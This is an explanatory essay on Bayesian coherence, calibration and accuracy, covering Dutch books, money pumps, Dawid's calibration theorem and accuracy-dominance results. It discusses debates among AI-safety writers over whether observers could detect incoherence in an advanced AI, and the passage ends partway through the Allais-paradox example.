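# Would an advanced AI have better-calibrated beliefs than humans, and could we then detect its incoherence?

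## What it means for beliefs to be coherent, calibrated and accurate

Researchers who study the safety of advanced AI often describe a capable system as an agent, meaning something that holds beliefs about the world, prefers some outcomes to others, and picks its actions accordingly. Many of them expect a very capable agent to be consistent, meaning that its beliefs agree with one another and its choices don't work against each other. That expectation is hard to test because choices depend on both beliefs and preferences, and an observer usually sees only the choices. Suppose an AI manages two warehouses with identical stock, and it pays for a night guard at one but turns down the same guard, at the same price, for the other. The AI may be inconsistent, or it may have learned that burglars are working the first street. An owner who hasn't heard about the burglars can't easily tell which.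 This raises the question of whether we can ever detect inconsistency in an AI that knows more than we do.

### Credences, and the rules they obey

Most of the vocabulary for this question comes from Bayesian epistemology, the part of philosophy that studies how strongly one ought to believe things. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone who is 80 per cent confident that the train will be on time has a credence of 0.8 that it will be. A prior is the set of credences an agent has before seeing the evidence in question. A detective might begin a case with a credence of 0.5 that the butler did it, 0.3 that the cook did and 0.2 that the gardener did.

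Conditionalization is the rule that, after learning some evidence, an agent's new credence in a claim should equal her old credence in that claim given the evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, the agent sets her credence in every possibility that the evidence rules out to zero, then scales up the remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1. If the detective learns that the gardener was abroad, she divides the other two credences by 0.8, which gives 0.625 for the butler and 0.375 for the cook. The butler remains five-thirds as likely as the cook.

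This rule determines how an agent updates its credences, but not the prior it starts with. The prior can change what the agent concludes from the same evidence. After seeing a hundred ravens, all of them black, most people would become more confident that the next raven will be black too. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, conditionalization alone doesn't require this. Someone who thinks of ravens as cards in an enormous shuffled deck, half black and half white, will grow *less* confident with each black one, without breaking any rule of probability. Subjective Bayesians accept this and permit every internally consistent prior. Objective Bayesians want further constraints, such as requiring an agent to spread its credence evenly over certain possibilities unless it has a reason not to, but that proposal has long been controversial.

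Both camps do accept the probability axioms as rules. No credence is below 0 or above 1. A claim that is true whatever happens ("it will rain or it won't") gets credence 1. If two claims can't both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the credences in each.

Everything else follows from these. For example, credences in A and in not-A must sum to 1, and "A and B" can never be more probable than A alone. Pettigrew, in *The Dutch Book Arguments*, illustrates the second point with sea levels, where nobody should be more confident in a rise of over two metres than in a rise of over one metre. A rise of over one metre is either a rise of over two or something in between, so by additivity the credence in it is the sum of the credences in those two possibilities, and neither can be negative.

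The axioms constrain the credences that an agent holds at one moment. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, distinguish these constraints from the norms for changing one's beliefs as evidence comes in. An agent that keeps thinking between two questions can therefore appear to violate the axioms when it hasn't. *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in mathematics and AI alignment, gives an example. A reasoner asked about a mathematical theorem A may give it a low probability. If it is next asked about "A and B", where B is a lemma that helps to prove A, it may see from the mention of B how the proof goes and give a higher probability. Together the two answers violate the rule that a conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts, but the reasoner never thought the conjunction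 more probable than the theorem at any one moment.

### Utilities, and choices under uncertainty

An agent has preferences as well as beliefs. Utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. In an example from Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an apple has a utility of 1, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5. The unit is arbitrary, so doubling all the numbers would not change how the agent behaves.

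The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the agent's credence in that outcome. Suppose someone offers to trade your apple for a coin flip that gives you an orange on heads and three plums on tails. If your credence in heads is 0.5, the offer has an expected utility of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75. Keeping the apple has a utility of 1, so you should trade. You should trade whatever your credence in heads, since both outcomes are better than an apple. With one plum instead of three, the trade is worth taking only if your credence in heads is above one third, and someone who sees you refuse can't tell whether you think heads is unlikely or don't much like oranges.

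In the talk *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) stressed that an agent's utility function, which encodes what it wants, is separate from its probability distribution, which encodes what it believes, and that the agent uses the two in very different ways.

An agent is coherent if its credences obey the probability axioms and its choices maximize expected utility under those credences. A coherence violation is any set of credences or choices that breaks either requirement.

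### Why incoherence might cost something

The traditional argument for following the axioms, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1920s and 1930s, is that an incoherent agent will accept bets that lose money no matter what happens.

The argument depends on a link between belief and action. If your credence in a claim is 0.6, you should be willing to pay $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true. If an agent has a credence of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A, a bookmaker can sell it a ticket on each for $60.

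| | A is true | A is false |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on A, bought for $60 | +$40 | −$60 |
| Ticket on not-A, bought for $60 | −$60 | +$40 |
| Total | −$20 | −$20 |

The agent has paid $120 for two tickets that will together return exactly $100. A set of bets that guarantees a loss like this is called a Dutch book. If the two credences had summed to less than 1, say 0.4 and 0.4, the bookmaker would have bought the tickets from the agent instead, paying $80 for a certain $100. The general theorem is that a Dutch book exists against any set of betting odds that violates the axioms. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved a converse in 1955, which is roughly that no Dutch book exists against odds that satisfy the axioms.

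How much this proves is disputed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* collects many objections. The "sure loss" happens only if the agent makes the bets, and it might decline them or never meet a clever bookmaker. A generous bookmaker could even take the other side of each bet and hand the agent a sure profit. So incoherent agents don't always end up poorer. I think most defenders would accept that the better reading treats the bets as a symptom of a flaw in the opinions behind the agent's prices. The agent regards each ticket as fairly priced, yet the pair is a bad deal by its own standards.

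Even on that reading, if the axioms require credence 1 in every logical truth, a mathematician with a credence of 0.5 in an unproved but provable conjecture is incoherent, and a bookmaker who had the proof could make a guaranteed profit by betting with her. But 0.5 may be a sensible response to what she knows. This sort of incoherence reflects the difficulty of logic more than foolishness, and every reasoner with limited computing power will have some of it.

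A companion argument concerns preferences and doesn't involve uncertainty. In Omohundro's talk, an agent drives in circles around the San Francisco Bay, and Arbital's version adds taxi fares. The agent prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. Starting in Berkeley, it pays $50 for a taxi to San Francisco, $50 more to go to San Jose, and $50 more to return to Berkeley. It has spent $150 to end up where it began, and its preferences would lead it to make the same trip again. This kind of cycle is called a money pump. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* has an academic version, in which a dean extracts $60 from a professor by leading her around a cycle of three job contracts.

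Behaviour of this kind is dominated, meaning that an available alternative would leave the agent better off by its own preferences, whatever happens. If the agent had stayed in Berkeley, it would have ended up in the same place with $150 more. This example assumes that the agent prefers more money to less, or wants something that money buys. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to find such loops in themselves and remove them, and much of the later argument depends on this prediction.

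The taxi story does not conclusively show that the agent is incoherent. The post *Consistencies as meta preferences* observes that a person who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and likes to spend weekends in San Jose will keep paying to travel this loop indefinitely, and that this is perfectly sensible. She wants to be in San Francisco on a working day and in San Jose on a Saturday. The $150 is wasted only if the agent cares about nothing except which of the three places it is in, and an observer can't tell whether that is so from the journeys alone.

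Both arguments also apply to real systems. Chadwick and colleagues (2025), cited in *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews 2026), a paper on using decision theory to evaluate AI systems, found that large language models state probabilities and preferences inconsistent enough for an adversary to build Dutch books and money pumps against them. This finding doesn't settle whether such a model has *beliefs* that contradict one another. Hofweber and colleagues note that a toaster can't be irrational, because the norms of rationality don't apply to toasters. They think the same may be true of a model trained only to predict text, since its internal states have no function beyond matching the text, but that further training that rewards truthful answers can give some of those states the function of beliefs, which is to be true.

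### Calibration and accuracy

The Dutch book worked the same way whether A was true or false. Two other standards do depend on the truth.

Calibration is the match between stated credences and frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, 70 per cent of the claims they give a credence of 70 per cent turn out true. Accuracy is how close credences come to the truth. It is commonly measured with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each credence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim turned out true and 0 if it turned out false. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, which is the worst possible.

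Here are ten days of rain forecasts from two imaginary forecasters. Ana studies the weather map each morning. Ben knows only the base rate, or overall frequency, of rain, which is one day in two this season.

| Day | Rain? | Ana's credence | Squared error | Ben's credence | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | yes | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | yes | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
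| 4 | yes | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 | no | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 6 | no | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 7 | no | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 8 | no | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 9 | no | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 10 | yes | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | | | 0.16 | | 0.25 |

Ana is calibrated because it rained on four of the five days to which she gave a 0.8 chance of rain, and on one of the five to which she gave 0.2. Ben is also calibrated, because he gave 0.5 on all ten days and it rained on five of them. But his forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella on a particular day, and his Brier score is worse than Ana's (0.25 compared with 0.16, where lower is better).

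A third forecaster, Cleo, sorts the days exactly as Ana does but rounds her forecasts to certainty, giving 1 on the first five days and 0 on the rest. She is badly calibrated, since one in five of her forecasts turns out false. Her Brier score is 0.20, which is worse than Ana's but better than Ben's 0.25. Telling wet days from dry ones lowers Ana's and Cleo's scores by 0.09 relative to Ben's, which is the squared distance between 0.5 and the rain frequencies of 0.8 and 0.2 in the two groups of days. The gap between Cleo's forecasts and those frequencies then adds 0.04 to her score, while Ana's forecasts match the frequencies and add nothing to hers.

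(Ten forecasts are far too few to judge calibration in practice. Even if the chance of rain on each of the first five days really were 0.8, independently of the others, exactly four wet days would come up only about 41 per cent of the time.)

All three forecasters are coherent if each one's credences in "rain" and "no rain" add up to 1. On the same condition, so is a fourth forecaster in the same town who gives rain a credence of 0.01 every day, even though this earns a Brier score of about 0.49. If Ana made an arithmetic mistake and gave "no rain" 0.05 too much each morning, a bookmaker could take $5 from her on every pair of $100 tickets, but her forecasts of rain would be as accurate as before.

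Psychologists call these two standards coherence and "correspondence". In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) describe judgments as coherent if they are consistent with the axioms of probability or with logic, and as having correspondence if they agree with the facts. Theorems connect accuracy with coherence, but they are different properties, and checking them takes different information. Andrews points out that one can test a set of stated probabilities for Dutch books without knowing which events occurred. He adds that a model which passes every such test behaves according to some prior and some utility function, and that "both could be terrible". To score an AI on calibration or accuracy, an observer has to find out what happened.

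## Whether good calibration brings coherence, or the reverse

On the usual definition of calibration, an incoherent forecaster can still be systematically well calibrated. People who expect a capable AI to be better calibrated than we are often also expect it to be more coherent, as though one followed from the other. Some psychologists have argued that it does. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, compare a forecaster to a ruler. A metre rule that is really 99 centimetres long gives consistent but wrong measurements, while an elastic one gives a different length each time and can be right only by luck. They liken incoherence to the elastic rule, and conclude that an incoherent judge is "logically, incapable of being systematically well-calibrated".

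### A calibrated agent that breaks the conjunction rule

Suppose that every morning an agent states its credence that the 8 o'clock train will be late (A) and its credence that the train will be both late and full (A and B).

| | Credence | How often it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Odd days: A | 0.4 | 45% |
| Odd days: A and B | 0.5 | 45% |
| Even days: A | 0.5 | 55% |
| Even days: A and B | 0.4 | 35% |

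To check calibration, we collect all the claims to which the agent gave a probability of 0.4. Half are "the train will be late" on odd days, which came true 45 per cent of the time, and half are "the train will be late and full" on even days, which came true 35 per cent of the time, so 40 per cent came true overall. Of the claims given 0.5, half are "late and full" on odd days, which came true 45 per cent of the time, and half are "late" on even days, which came true 55 per cent of the time, so 50 per cent came true overall. The agent is perfectly calibrated, yet on every odd day it is more confident that the train will be late and full than that it will be late.

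The trick is that errors on one claim cancel errors on another. An observer who checked A by itself would notice that trains given a 0.4 chance of being late were late 45 per cent of the time. But checking each claim separately doesn't catch every such agent. Here is one that passes, with three kinds of day that are equally common:

| Credence in A | How often A happens | Credence in "A and B" | How often both happen |
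|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 45% | 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.4 | 35% | 0.3 | 30% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 0.5 | 55% |

A comes true on 40 per cent of the days when the agent gives it a credence of 0.4, and "A and B" comes true on 50 per cent of the days when the agent gives it 0.5. The other two credences also match the observed frequencies exactly. The agent still breaks the conjunction rule on a third of all days.

To catch every violation, the observer has to sort the days by the *pair* of credences. On the days when the agent says 0.4 and 0.5, calibration would require the train to be late 40 per cent of the time and both late and full 50 per cent of the time, which is impossible. Frequencies over a single set of days always obey the probability axioms, so an agent whose whole set of credences matches them must obey the axioms too. Wright and colleagues' conclusion would hold for this stricter test, but they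 define calibration in the ordinary way, by pooling all the events that got the same number. The stricter test is also hard to run, because an AI that states credences in twenty related claims may never give the same twenty numbers twice.

### Why a coherent agent expects to be calibrated

Coherence doesn't guarantee calibration either, as the forecaster who gave rain a probability of 0.01 every day showed. The statistician Joseph Kadane describes a more extreme case, a coherent person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. Kadane doubts that many days would pass before something happened that this person had given probability zero.

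Kadane was commenting on a theorem that seems to point the other way. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster must *expect* to be calibrated. His forecaster starts with a prior over every possible course of the weather. Each evening he learns whether it rained, conditionalizes, and states his credence in rain tomorrow. Someone then tests him on a set of days, chosen by any rule that decides whether to include a day before anyone knows its weather. The rule can pick out the days when he said about 0.3, but not the days that stayed dry. Dawid showed that, under the forecaster's own prior, the probability is 1 that if the set goes on forever, the gap between the share of rainy days in it and his average forecast for those days will shrink to zero.

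When a forecaster says 0.3, he thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the gap between the outcome (1 or 0, as in the Brier score) and his forecast will be 0.7, and a 70 per cent chance that it will be −0.3, which averages to zero. His expected gap is zero every day, whatever has happened before, so he expects the gaps to add up like a gambler's winnings in a fair game and their average to shrink towards zero over time.

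All of this is according to the forecaster's own beliefs. Kadane's odd-and-even forecaster is also certain of being perfectly calibrated. A coherent AI would sincerely tell us that it expected to be calibrated, whether or not it was, so its statement would not be evidence of calibration.

Dawid also describes a subtler failure. Suppose a forecaster assumes that each day has the same unknown chance of rain, independently of the other days. If he starts with no view about that chance, then after r rainy days out of n his credence in rain tomorrow is (r + 1)/(n + 2). Now suppose it rains on half of all days, but on 80 per cent of days that follow a rainy day. His forecasts settle near 0.5, so he passes the ordinary calibration check, but his forecasts for days after rain are too low. More data won't correct this, because his prior rules out the possibility that the chance of rain depends on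 the previous day's weather.

The theorem is awkward for anyone who discovers that they are badly calibrated. Suppose that each day a forecaster names a temperature that he thinks tomorrow is equally likely to be above or below. If 80 of the first 100 days turn out warmer than he named, then to stay coherent he has to regard this as a fluke, one with a chance of less than one in a billion. Most people would decide that their forecasts were too low and raise them. But Dawid wrote, "If you wish to recalibrate sequential forecasts, you are being incoherent." He took this as a reason to doubt that coherence is always the right standard. He thought a forecaster should treat his own credences like a statistical program, which people modify or throw away when its predictions fail.

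Kadane was less troubled, because a complete prior would already specify how to respond to every possible run of warm days, leaving nothing to correct. But he thought no human could write down such a prior.

Dawid doubted that any prior could be calibrated whatever the weather did, and Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none can. For any prior, we can imagine weather that depends on the forecast, so that the real chance of rain is 0.8 whenever the forecast is 0.3, and every other forecast is wrong in a similar way. Real weather doesn't respond to forecasts, but prices and elections sometimes do.

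Dawid's theorem also requires that the forecaster learn the outcome of each forecast before making the next. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) showed that without this feedback, a forecaster who considers the events interchangeable expects to be calibrated only if she also regards them as independent. For example, suppose she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that an old atlas is right throughout and a 30 per cent chance that it is wrong throughout. She is coherent in giving each of a hundred claims from the atlas a probability of 0.7, but she knows in advance that either all of them or none of them will turn out true.

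One dissenting paper, *The calibration question* (1984), rejects long-run frequency as the measure of calibration and proposes a definition that applies to a person's whole body of opinion. Under this definition, every coherent opinion is well calibrated, including the odd-and-even forecaster's. The definition is therefore no use to someone who wants to know whether to trust the forecasts.

### Calibration without knowledge

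A forecaster can also be calibrated without knowing anything about the subject. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, showed that by choosing forecasts partly at random, a forecaster can get arbitrarily close to perfect calibration in the long run on any sequence of events.

The randomness is essential. If the forecaster followed a fixed rule, an opponent who knew the rule could invent a sequence in which it rained exactly when the forecast was below 0.5, making the forecasts badly calibrated. An opponent can't do this when the forecast depends on a random draw that hasn't happened yet.

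One simple procedure uses no information about the weather except whether it rained on past days. The forecaster keeps a record for each number they might announce, showing whether rain has followed it too often or too seldom. Each day the forecaster finds two neighbouring numbers, the lower with too much rain on its record and the higher with too little, and announces one of them at random. Rain would make the lower number's record worse and the higher number's record better, and a dry day would do the opposite. With the right odds, the expected harm and benefit nearly cancel whether or not it rains, so the errors grow much more slowly than the number of days.

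This is why *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2023) recommends judging experts by the Brier score instead of by calibration alone. The Brier score separated Ana, who studied the weather map, from Ben, who didn't. Foster and Hart also show that anyone can repair another person's calibration as the forecasts come in, by replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on the earlier days that got the same forecast. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the part that was due to bad calibration, whatever the weather does.

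Adjusting an agent's probabilities to match its track record can make it less coherent. Suppose an AI gives rain a probability of 0.7 and no rain 0.3. Across all topics, its 0.7 forecasts have come true 60 per cent of the time and its 0.3 forecasts 30 per cent. After the adjustment, it gives rain 0.6 and no rain 0.3. These add up to 0.9 instead of 1, so the AI is open to a Dutch book even though its forecasts are better calibrated overall.

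### Accuracy has a firmer link to coherence

Calibration can hide incoherence because errors in opposite directions cancel. Squared errors can't cancel, so accuracy is harder to combine with incoherence.

The agent from the Dutch book example has credences of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A. If A is true, its squared errors are 0.16 and 0.36, and if A is false they are 0.36 and 0.16, so the total is 0.52 either way. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would have totalled 0.50 either way, and the agent could have worked this out without learning anything about A. One set of credences accuracy-dominates another if, as here, it is more accurate whatever happens.

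De Finetti showed that, for squared error, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that dominates it, and that nothing dominates a coherent set. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce built on this to argue for the probability axioms without appealing to betting. Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved the result for every continuous scoring rule that is "proper", meaning that you minimize your expected penalty by stating your real credence. Squared error is proper: if your credence is 0.6, you expect a penalty of 0.24 for saying so and 0.2425 for saying 0.65. Plain distance from the truth isn't proper, since you would expect a penalty of 0.48 for saying 0.6 and only 0.47 for saying 0.65. The choice of rule matters because, measured by plain distance, the agent with 0.6 and 0.6 has a total error of 1, the same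 as the agent with 0.5 and 0.5, so incoherence adds no error.

The proof can be drawn on a graph, with the credence in A on one axis and the credence in not-A on the other. The truth is at one of two corners, (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the coherent pairs lie on the line between them. The nearest point on the line to (0.6, 0.6) is (0.5, 0.5), and moving there brings the agent closer to both corners. With more claims there are more corners, one for each way things could turn out, and the coherent sets of credences fill the region between them. Moving to the nearest point of that region still brings the agent closer to every corner.

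*How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) restates the theorem with the size of the gain. For squared error, the improvement is at least the squared distance the agent has to move to make its beliefs coherent. In the example this is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, which is the difference between 0.52 and 0.50. The result also applies to the calibrated train forecaster. On odd days it could replace 0.4 and 0.5 with 0.45 and 0.45, and its total squared error would fall by at least 0.005 whether or not the train was late or full.

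The theorem shows that for any incoherent set of credences, a more accurate coherent set exists. It doesn't follow that an accurate agent has found that set, or that coherent agents are more accurate than incoherent ones.

| Credence in A | Credence in not-A | Total squared error if A is true | If A is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 1.30 |
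| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 1.28 |

If A is true, the incoherent agent with credences of 0.9 in A and 0.3 in not-A does far better than the coherent one with 0.5 in each. Knowing something about A lowers its total squared error by 0.40, and moving to the coherent credences 0.8 and 0.2 would lower it by only another 0.02. Someone training an AI for accuracy might therefore reasonably work on its knowledge first.

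Finding the better set can also be hard. For A and not-A, it takes one subtraction. But thirty claims can be true or false in about a billion combinations, and the agent has to know which of these are possible. If one of the claims is an unproved theorem, the agent has to prove it to work that out.

Still, the theorem limits how incoherent a very accurate agent can be. Total error is never negative, so an agent's total squared error on a set of related claims is at least its squared distance from coherence. If the total for A and not-A is 0.02, the two credences must add up to between about 0.86 and 1.14.

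The limit is much weaker for uncertain matters. On tosses of a fair coin, nobody's total score for heads and tails can average less than 0.5 in the long run, and a limit of 0.5 rules out nothing, since no pair of credences is further from coherence than that. An observer who knew the coin was fair could conclude more. If an agent gave the same two credences on every toss and averaged 0.52, it would be only 0.02 above the best possible score, so its credences would have to be close to the real chances, which are coherent. But if an AI knows more than we do about some subject, we usually don't know the best possible score.

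### Whether coherent people are more accurate

Psychologists have compared coherence and accuracy in people, with mixed results. Wright and colleagues report that two of their earlier studies, from 1988 and 1994, found no significant relationship between the coherence and calibration of people's probability judgments. In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) argue that this isn't evidence that no relationship exists, because the studies were too small to detect one reliably, and because errors in opposite directions cancelled out in the coherence measure but added up in the accuracy measure.

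Mellers and colleagues began with people already known to be accurate, the "superforecasters" who made up the top 2 per cent in each year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. In one survey, 67 superforecasters, 90 regular forecasters from the same tournament and 186 undergraduates answered five problems that called for Bayes' rule. In the cancer problem, 1 per cent of women at a routine screening have breast cancer, and the test is positive for 80 per cent of those who have it and 9.6 per cent of those who don't. Respondents had to work out the probability that a woman with a positive test has cancer, which is about 7.8 per cent.

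| Correct to within one percentage point | Superforecasters | Regular forecasters | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked engine part | 46% | 19% | 6% |
| Die and urns | 34% | 13% | 5% |
| Breast cancer | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| Cookie jars | 55% | 28% | 28% |
| HIV test | 78% | 49% | 44% |

The superforecasters did better on every problem. Training may partly explain this, since some of them had been trained in probabilistic reasoning and none of the regular forecasters had. It seems more telling that most of the superforecasters got three of the five problems wrong, and that their wrong answers were generally about as far off as those in the other groups. People can evidently be among the world's best forecasters without reliably applying Bayes' rule when given the numbers.

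Collins and colleagues tested whether coherence could identify people whose judgements deserve more weight. They reanalysed the answers of 58 undergraduates, who had given probabilities for four related claims on each of 60 topics. One set of claims was that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he wasn't, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was. They moved each student's answers to the nearest coherent set, then averaged them across simulated groups, giving more weight to students whose original answers were closer to coherent. In the best case, with groups of 100 and the heaviest weighting, this reduced the average error by 21.4 per cent compared with an unweighted average. Every student's answers were already coherent when they were averaged, so accuracy dominance can't explain the gain.

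The gain nearly disappeared when the researchers weighted students by their coherence on the *other* 59 topics, so coherence mostly indicated who knew the answer to a particular question, not who was a good judge in general. A student who knows that Armstrong was first will give 1 to Armstrong, 0 to Aldrin and 1 to "one or the other" without thinking about consistency. But a student who is guessing has to remember earlier guesses to stay consistent, and the method did work better when other topics came between the related claims.

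Even then it could fail badly. A student who is certain that Aldrin was first will answer 0, 1 and 1, which is as coherent as the right answers.

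## How a free choice of beliefs can make any behaviour coherent

We know that the student who was certain that Buzz Aldrin walked on the moon first had coherent credences because the student wrote them down. An observer of an AI often sees only its actions. The observer rationalizes those actions by finding credences and a utility function under which they maximize expected utility. To show that the actions are incoherent, the observer has to show that no such credences and utility function exist. But if any credences are allowed, the observer can rationalize almost any behaviour.

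The AI researcher Richard Ngo made a version of this argument in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). He was responding to the claim on Arbital that people won't be able to predict any particular coherence violation in a highly optimized agent. Ngo first asked what behaviour would count as a violation.

### States and histories

The usual definition of coherent preferences comes from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. The theorem has four axioms. The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness). If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C (transitivity). No outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else (continuity). And if the agent prefers one lottery to another, mixing the same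 third lottery into both in the same proportion doesn't change that preference (independence). An agent that satisfies all four axioms acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function.

As Ngo points out, the theorem describes all of an agent's preferences at a single moment, including preferences between lotteries that nobody will ever offer it. Someone watching an AI sees only a small number of choices spread out over time, and has to decide what counts as an outcome before applying the theorem to them. Ngo considers defining an outcome as either the state of the world at one instant or the world's whole history. An agent that pays for taxis around a circle of cities has incoherent preferences about which city to be in, but its preferences about histories may be coherent if it likes the ones that contain round trips.

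If outcomes are histories, nothing an agent does can be incoherent, because we can assign a utility of 1 to every history in which the agent acts exactly as it did and 0 to all others. Rohin Shah, the AI safety researcher whose criticism of Arbital's argument prompted Ngo's essay, described a general way to do this for any policy, the rule that determines an agent's next action after any history so far. His utility function gives the agent one point whenever it does what its policy prescribes, and none otherwise. The agent earns a point at every step, so it couldn't have done better. By this definition, even a robot that only twitches maximizes expected utility. Shah concluded that an AI can be an expected utility maximizer without pursuing a goal in any ordinary sense.

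Treating outcomes as states avoids this, but it rules out preferences that seem sensible. Ngo imagines an author who wants at least one person to read her book in each of the next thousand years. You couldn't tell from a snapshot of the world whether she had succeeded, since the records of earlier readers might be lost or forged. Shah suggested a musician who wants to play a song all the way through, and wouldn't be satisfied to play the last note while falsely believing he had played the rest. No theorem requires a coherent agent to care about states rather than histories.

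Even an agent that does care only about states never returns to exactly the same one. After the taxi ride it is slightly older, perhaps sunburnt, and it remembers the trip. Ngo gives the example of someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts it a second later. We would normally call this inconsistent, but strictly speaking the second offer was for something different, namely an ice cream together with the memory of having refused one. We ignore the difference because we assume that nobody cares about it, and the axioms don't require an agent to share our view of what matters. (Ngo later added a note saying that he had lost confidence in his two definitions, though he still stood by the broad argument.)

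The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed rescuing Arbital's claim by grouping together histories that no optimization process in our part of the universe is likely to distinguish between. Such a process could be a person, a company, natural selection or the training of an AI. Nobody cares whether a robot twitches left-left-right or left-right-left, so both histories belong to one group and have to get the same utility. Shah's recipe then fails, because it depends on ranking one exact sequence of twitches above all the others.

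But Dai's grouping doesn't quite show that the robot is incoherent. If every sequence of twitches has the same utility, the robot loses nothing by choosing any of them, so its choice is coherent. Ngo came to see this as a problem for states too, since an agent that is indifferent to everything is coherent whatever it does. An observer can show that an agent is incoherent only if the agent gives up something it cares about, which is why the standard examples nearly always involve paying somebody.

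Shah agrees that nobody would deliberately build an AI that wanted one particular sequence of twitches, but he regards this as a fact about the people who build AIs, which can't be derived from the coherence theorems. Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that the theorems still correspond to real incentives. An agent gains by repairing its own incoherent preferences, the people or processes that produce agents have reason to make them coherent, and coherent agents have some advantage in competition. Yudkowsky similarly argues that if training grades an AI on its results, an AI that goes around in circles will get worse grades, so a preference for circular histories is unlikely to survive.

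I think these replies make it reasonable to set aside the strangest utility functions. They don't yet say anything about strange beliefs.

### A prior for every record

When Ngo revised his essay, he considered agents that, unlike those discussed so far, don't know what their actions will lead to. We can ask such an agent only to do what it *believes* is best, so an observer has to work out its beliefs. Ngo thought that observers couldn't deduce these from the agent's behaviour or, in general, from its internal workings. The closest he could get to a definition was that an agent is coherent if, for some prior and some coherent set of preferences, an agent that conditionalized on its evidence would have made the same choices. He concluded that every finite record of actions passes this test, because some "pathological prior" will always justify it.

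Suppose an AI that wants only money keeps putting $1 coins into an ordinary parking meter. Its utility function is very simple, and Dai's grouping gives us no reason to object to it. Now suppose the AI starts with a credence of 1/2 that the meter will pay out $10 after the first coin, 1/4 that it will pay out after the second, 1/8 after the third, and so on. When the first coin produces nothing, the AI rules out the first possibility and doubles its credence in each of the others, so it now has a credence of 1/2 that the second coin will work. The same thing happens after every coin. Each dollar therefore always seems to buy an even chance of $10, for an expected profit of $4, so the AI should carry on until it runs out of coins.

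Ten coins in a row producing nothing does not show that the AI is incoherent, even though it initially gave that outcome a probability of less than one in a thousand. Unlikely things happen to coherent agents too, and with a different prior the run would not be surprising. If the AI was certain from the start that only the hundredth coin would release $1,000, it expected to get nothing for the first ninety-nine.

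The obvious remedy is to require a reasonable prior. Ngo objects that "reasonable" is vague and that there is no consensus on what it means. Subjective and objective Bayesians have long disagreed about this, and even those who want to rule out the AI's belief about parking meters haven't agreed on a rule for doing so. Most of us would still call that belief unreasonable, because we know how parking meters work. Such judgments are much harder to make when the AI is dealing with something it understands better than we do.

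### The Allais switch

Much milder beliefs are enough to rationalize one of the standard examples of incoherence, which comes from a paradox described by the economist Maurice Allais. In Arbital's simplified version, most people offered either $1 million for certain or a 90 per cent chance of $5 million take the certain million. But when the options are a 10 per cent chance of $1 million and a 9 per cent chance of $5 million, most choose the 9 per cent chance of $5 million.

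Arbital's article shows how an agent with both preferences can lose two cents. Someone is about to roll two ten-sided dice, one after the other, to produce a number from 00 to 99. A switch determines what the agent will win.

| Switch | 00 to 89 | 90 | 91 to 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | nothing | $5 million |

The switch starts at A, which gives a 10 per cent chance of $1 million. The agent pays a cent to move it to B, which gives a 9 per cent chance of $5 million. The first die comes up 9, so A would now guarantee the $1 million, while B would give a 90 per cent chance of $5 million. The agent pays another cent to move the switch back to A, which leaves the switch where it started and the agent two cents poorer.

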